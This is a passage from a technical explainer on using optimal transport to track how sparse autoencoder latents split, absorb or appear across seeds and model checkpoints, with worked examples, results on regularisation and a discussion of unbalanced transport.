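| In financial reports | 20% | 0.45 | 1.11 | Born |
| In history | 18% | 0.42 | 1.15 | Born |
| In fiction | 16% | 0.40 | 1.20 | Born |

One-to-one matching would also record the parent's death. In the plan, the five fractions add up to 100% of the parent's energy, and each child receives all of its energy from the parent. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that, for a parent and its children considered alone, every valid plan gives these fractions because the children's energies determine them.

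The cost is less informative. It averages 1.10 over the five children, more than half the maximum, although together they carry exactly the parent's information. A single month latent that had changed a lot, with an activation similarity of 0.45 to the old one, would also receive 100% of its energy at a cost of 1.10. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by summing the partners' activations. The sum of the five children has an activation similarity of 1 with the parent, while the single latent's similarity remains 0.45.

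### An absorbed general latent

For absorption, suppose dictionary A has a general latent for computer code, which fires on 100 tokens, and a specific latent for Python, which fires on 80 of them. Both fire at strength 1, and their directions are perpendicular. In dictionary B, the Python latent has absorbed the general one. It fires at $\sqrt{2}$ on the 80 Python tokens, and the general latent fires only on the other 20. The cheapest plan, in units of energy, is:

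| | Other code (20) | Python with absorbed code (160) |
|---|---|---|
| Code (100) | 20 | 80 |
| Python (80) | 0 | 80 |

The general latent keeps 20% of its energy in its narrowed version and sends 80% to the absorbing latent. The 80% is exactly the share $\varphi$ that absorption removed. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that this holds for any $\varphi$ in their model, where the cheapest plan is

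$$P_0 = \begin{pmatrix} (1-\varphi)\,a_{\mathrm{gen}} & \varphi\, a_{\mathrm{gen}} \\ 0 & a_{\mathrm{sp}} \end{pmatrix}.$$

One-to-one matching would pair the two Python latents, which have a similarity of 1. The general latent and its narrowed version have a similarity of only 0.45, so the matching would report the death of the first and the birth of the second. Nearest-neighbour matching from A to B would instead report a merger, because both latents in A are most similar to the absorbing latent in B. If Python made up only 30% of the code, one-to-one matching would report both latents as stable, but the plan would still assign 30% of the general latent's energy to the absorbing latent.

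Both proofs concern a few latents in isolation. In a full dictionary, every latent competes for the same energy, and a third latent that often fires on code could receive some of it. The absorption model also assumes that the two features have proportional strengths wherever they occur together. Even a perfect plan describes only the dictionaries, and it would be the same if the model itself had combined the two features on Python tokens.

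### Entropy regularisation

The cheapest plan can change abruptly when two possible partners are almost equally similar. Suvorikova and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the cost:

$$P_\varepsilon = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{j,k} P_{jk}\,c_{jk} + \varepsilon\, \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, a \otimes b) .$$

Here $a \otimes b$ is a plan that ignores similarity and spreads each latent's energy across the whole other dictionary, in proportion to the energies of the latents there. The KL term measures how far $P$ is from this plan. A small $\varepsilon$ keeps $P$ close to a plan that would be best without the KL term, while a large $\varepsilon$ spreads the energy more evenly. There is always exactly one best plan, and Sinkhorn iteration finds it by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns.

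The disadvantage is that every pair receives some energy, including pairs that never fire together. To measure this blurring, Suvorikova and colleagues compared each SAE with itself, where all of a latent's energy should go to its own copy. The table gives the results for SAEs of 64 latents trained on TinyStories-1M, a very small language model trained on children's stories. The last column compares different seeds instead, and counts partners in a way that keeps many tiny assignments from adding much to the total.

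| $\varepsilon$ | Energy sent to the latent's own copy | Effective number of partners in another SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 100% | 2.7 |
| 0.10 | 99.8% | 5.7 |
| 0.30 | 68.8% | 24.0 |
| 0.60 | 20.8% | 39.3 |

The number of partners is therefore weak evidence of splitting unless $\varepsilon$ is small. The total cost also needs a baseline. At $\varepsilon = 0.30$, two SAEs from different seeds had an average cost of about 1.03 on stories about animals, but comparing an SAE with itself already gave a cost of about 0.38.

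Blurring was much worse in Pythia-160M. At $\varepsilon = 0.10$, only 28% to 29% of the energy went to the right latent in a self-comparison, compared with 77% to 81% for GPT-2 small. Many latents in the Pythia dictionaries must have similar firing patterns, since the number of latents can't explain the blurring. In a dictionary of 3,072 equally strong latents that never fired together, practically all the energy would return to the right latent at this setting. If a dictionary consisted of two equally strong latents with an activation similarity of 0.9, 12% of each latent's energy would go to the other's copy. The blurring makes fractions for individual Pythia latents hard to interpret at $\varepsilon = 0.10$.

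Reducing $\varepsilon$ makes the plan sharper but more sensitive to errors in the costs. If every cost is accurate to within $\delta$, the share of total energy assigned to any fixed group of pairs changes by at most $\delta/\varepsilon$. Errors of 0.01 could therefore affect up to 10% of the total energy at $\varepsilon = 0.10$ and up to a third at $\varepsilon = 0.03$. A checkpoint study should report the self-comparison and repeat its analysis at several values of $\varepsilon$.

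### Partial matches and weak latents across seeds

Suvorikova and colleagues compare only SAEs trained from different seeds on the same frozen model, so their experiments provide controls for checkpoint studies but no evidence about checkpoints. For TinyStories-1M, they trained five top-k SAEs and later fifteen more. For TinyStories-33M, GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, they trained five at width 3,072 and five at width 6,144, then five more at width 3,072. They trained and evaluated all the SAEs on children's stories.

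Two latents from TinyStories-1M match only partially, though both fire most strongly on words such as "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, at $\varepsilon = 0.10$, the plan assigned 98.75% of the first latent's energy to the second. This was only 54.76% of the second latent's energy, so the second has about 1.8 times the first's weight. The second is probably broader, because listed family words account for 54% of its energy and 81% of the first's. One-to-one matching would either accept or reject the pair and would not record where the rest of the second latent's energy came from.

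However, the fractions depend on both how many tokens a latent fires on and how strongly it fires. If both latents fired on exactly the same tokens, but the second fired 1.34 times as strongly relative to its dictionary, the weights would have the same ratio. Their activation similarity would then be 1, so researchers should report activation similarity with the fractions.

Weak latents still affect the transport cost when latents are weighted by energy. Suvorikova and colleagues ranked the latents in each SAE by energy and divided them into groups with about 50%, 40% and 10% of the total energy. In the three larger models, the strongest group accounted for 16% to 29% of the transport cost, and the weakest for 28% to 40%. In Pythia, the strongest group contained only 12 to 16 latents. A higher transport cost between two checkpoints could therefore come largely from weak latents that also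 differ between seeds. Splitting the cost by energy group in both the checkpoint comparison and the control would show whether it does.

The choice of text also affects the result. With the TinyStories-1M dictionaries fixed, the average cost was 2.6% higher on stories about families than on stories about animals, and it was higher for all 190 pairs among the 20 SAEs. About 64% of the difference came from changes in the latents' energies and 36% from changes in how they fired together. The larger models showed no consistent difference between the topics. A study that used different text at each checkpoint could mistake a difference between texts for a change in the model.

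A small sample can also miss rare features. In an artificial test, one type of document made up 0.5% of the data but had a large effect on the energies. Of 200 samples of 64 documents, 145 contained no document of this type, and in each of these the 95% confidence intervals failed to cover all the true values.

### Which similarity to use between checkpoints

The costs for a plan between checkpoints are best based on activation similarity, because a rotation of the activation space would make decoder cosines meaningless. Both the energies and the costs then depend only on activations.

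The choice of similarity measure makes a large difference even on one model. In TinyStories-1M, only 1.1% of latents had a nearest neighbour in another SAE with a decoder cosine similarity of at least 0.7. With activation similarity and the same threshold, 29% to 31% did, depending on the topic.

Suvorikova and colleagues also define causal similarity, which compares how removing each latent changes the model's output. Between checkpoints, these effects could differ because the later layers changed, even if the latent did not. Matching by causal similarity can also give the wrong plan for absorption. In one constructed case, the general and specific features affect the output in opposite directions, and the general feature is twice as strong, so the absorbing latent has the opposite effect to the original specific latent. The optimal plan then assigns as much of the specific latent's energy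 as possible to the narrowed general latent, although the two never fire together.

Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, use transport to measure the distance between two latents. They represent each latent by the tokens on which it fires most strongly, weighted by activation. They place these tokens in one shared space and calculate how far the first latent's tokens must move to match the second's. They then match each latent to the nearest one in the other dictionary. In the plan of Suvorikova and colleagues, transport instead divides energy among all the latents.

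Under this rule, two latents can be close without firing on any of the same tokens. Latents for January to June and for July to December never fire together, but they probably fire in similar contexts. The rule could therefore help researchers find the parts of a split, but it could also pair distinct features that occur in similar contexts. Absorption may be hard to detect this way, because a general latent could stop firing on some tokens while the tokens that activate it most strongly stay the same.

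Cao and colleagues tested the method between layers of finished models. A language model judged 58.6% of its matches between layers 12 and 13 of Gemma 2 2B to be similar, compared with 20.4% for nearest-neighbour matching by decoder cosine. Between layers 5 and 6 of GPT-2, the figures were 68.2% and 66.2%. To compare two checkpoints, the activations of either one could serve as the shared space. The method matches every latent, even one with no true counterpart, but Cao and colleagues prove that a match is reliable if the gap between the best and second-best distances is more than twice the largest estimation error. When a parent latent has two children, its match could easily fail this test, which would at least mark the match as ambiguous.

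### Why the plan cannot identify a birth

Because a transport plan has to assign all the energy, it gives partners even to a latent for an entirely new feature. Suppose the early dictionary has latents for numerals and commas, each with an energy of 50. The later dictionary has the same two latents and a new one for question words, also with an energy of 50. After normalisation, each early latent has half of the total and each later one has a third. The cheapest plan is:

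| | Numerals (1/3) | Commas (1/3) | Question words (1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals (1/2) | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Commas (1/2) | 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

Numerals and commas each seem to have lost a third of their energy to question words, although neither has changed. More generally, if a group of features grows from 10% to 15% of the total energy, at least 5% of the total must come from latents outside the group.

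The costs show that the latent for question words receives all its energy from latents that never fire with it, at the maximum cost of 2. Suvorikova and colleagues define a fraction that counts only partners below a chosen cost. With a limit of 1, which corresponds to an activation similarity of 0.5, the latent for question words would have no accepted energy, but neither would the five month latents in the earlier split, because their costs are all above 1.

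Unbalanced transport removes the requirement to assign everything. *Scaling Algorithms for Unbalanced Transport Problems* (2016) provides methods that let a plan create and destroy energy as well as move it. *Learning Partial Graph Matching via Optimal Partial Transport* (2024) matches graphs using a related version in which the optimisation determines how much to leave unassigned. Suvorikova and colleagues prove a stability result for unbalanced plans, but their experiments use only balanced ones.

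For example, suppose leaving a unit of energy unassigned costs $\lambda$ in each dictionary. Assigning it to a pair then saves money only if

$$c_{jk} < 2\lambda, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \rho_{\mathrm{act}}(j,k) > 1 - \lambda .$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$ and unnormalised energies, numerals and commas would match completely, and question words would correctly remain unassigned. The parent and all five children in the month example would also remain unassigned, which would again look like one death and five births. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.7 would match the month latents but also allow matches between unrelated latents with similarities just above 0.3. A same-checkpoint control could help researchers choose $\lambda$ by measuring how much energy stays unassigned when the model has not changed.

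Unnormalised energies can also make existing features look new. If every activation grows by a factor of 1.5 between checkpoints, the total energy grows by a factor of 2.25, and at least 56% of the later energy stays unassigned even though no feature is new. Researchers could rescale the later energies by the typical growth among latents with very similar firing patterns. This assumes that the relative strength of those latents' features has stayed the same.

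### Plans across several checkpoints

Plans for successive checkpoints can be combined by multiplying fractions. If a latent sends 40% of its energy to a child at the second checkpoint, and the child sends 50% of its energy to a grandchild at the third, the grandchild receives 20% of the original energy by this route. Adding the contributions from all routes gives the combined plan. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that when latents only split further at each step, the combined plan equals the direct plan between the first and last dictionaries, provided there is no regularisation.

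The result can be wrong if the middle dictionary is coarser than the other two. Suppose the first and third dictionaries have the same four latents, one for the months of each season, with equal energies, while the second has one latent for all the months. The combined plan sends a quarter of each season's energy to every season, as if the model had reorganised its representation. One-to-one matching between successive checkpoints at a threshold of 0.5 would count three deaths followed by three births. Comparing the first and third dictionaries directly avoids both errors, because it matches each season entirely to itself.
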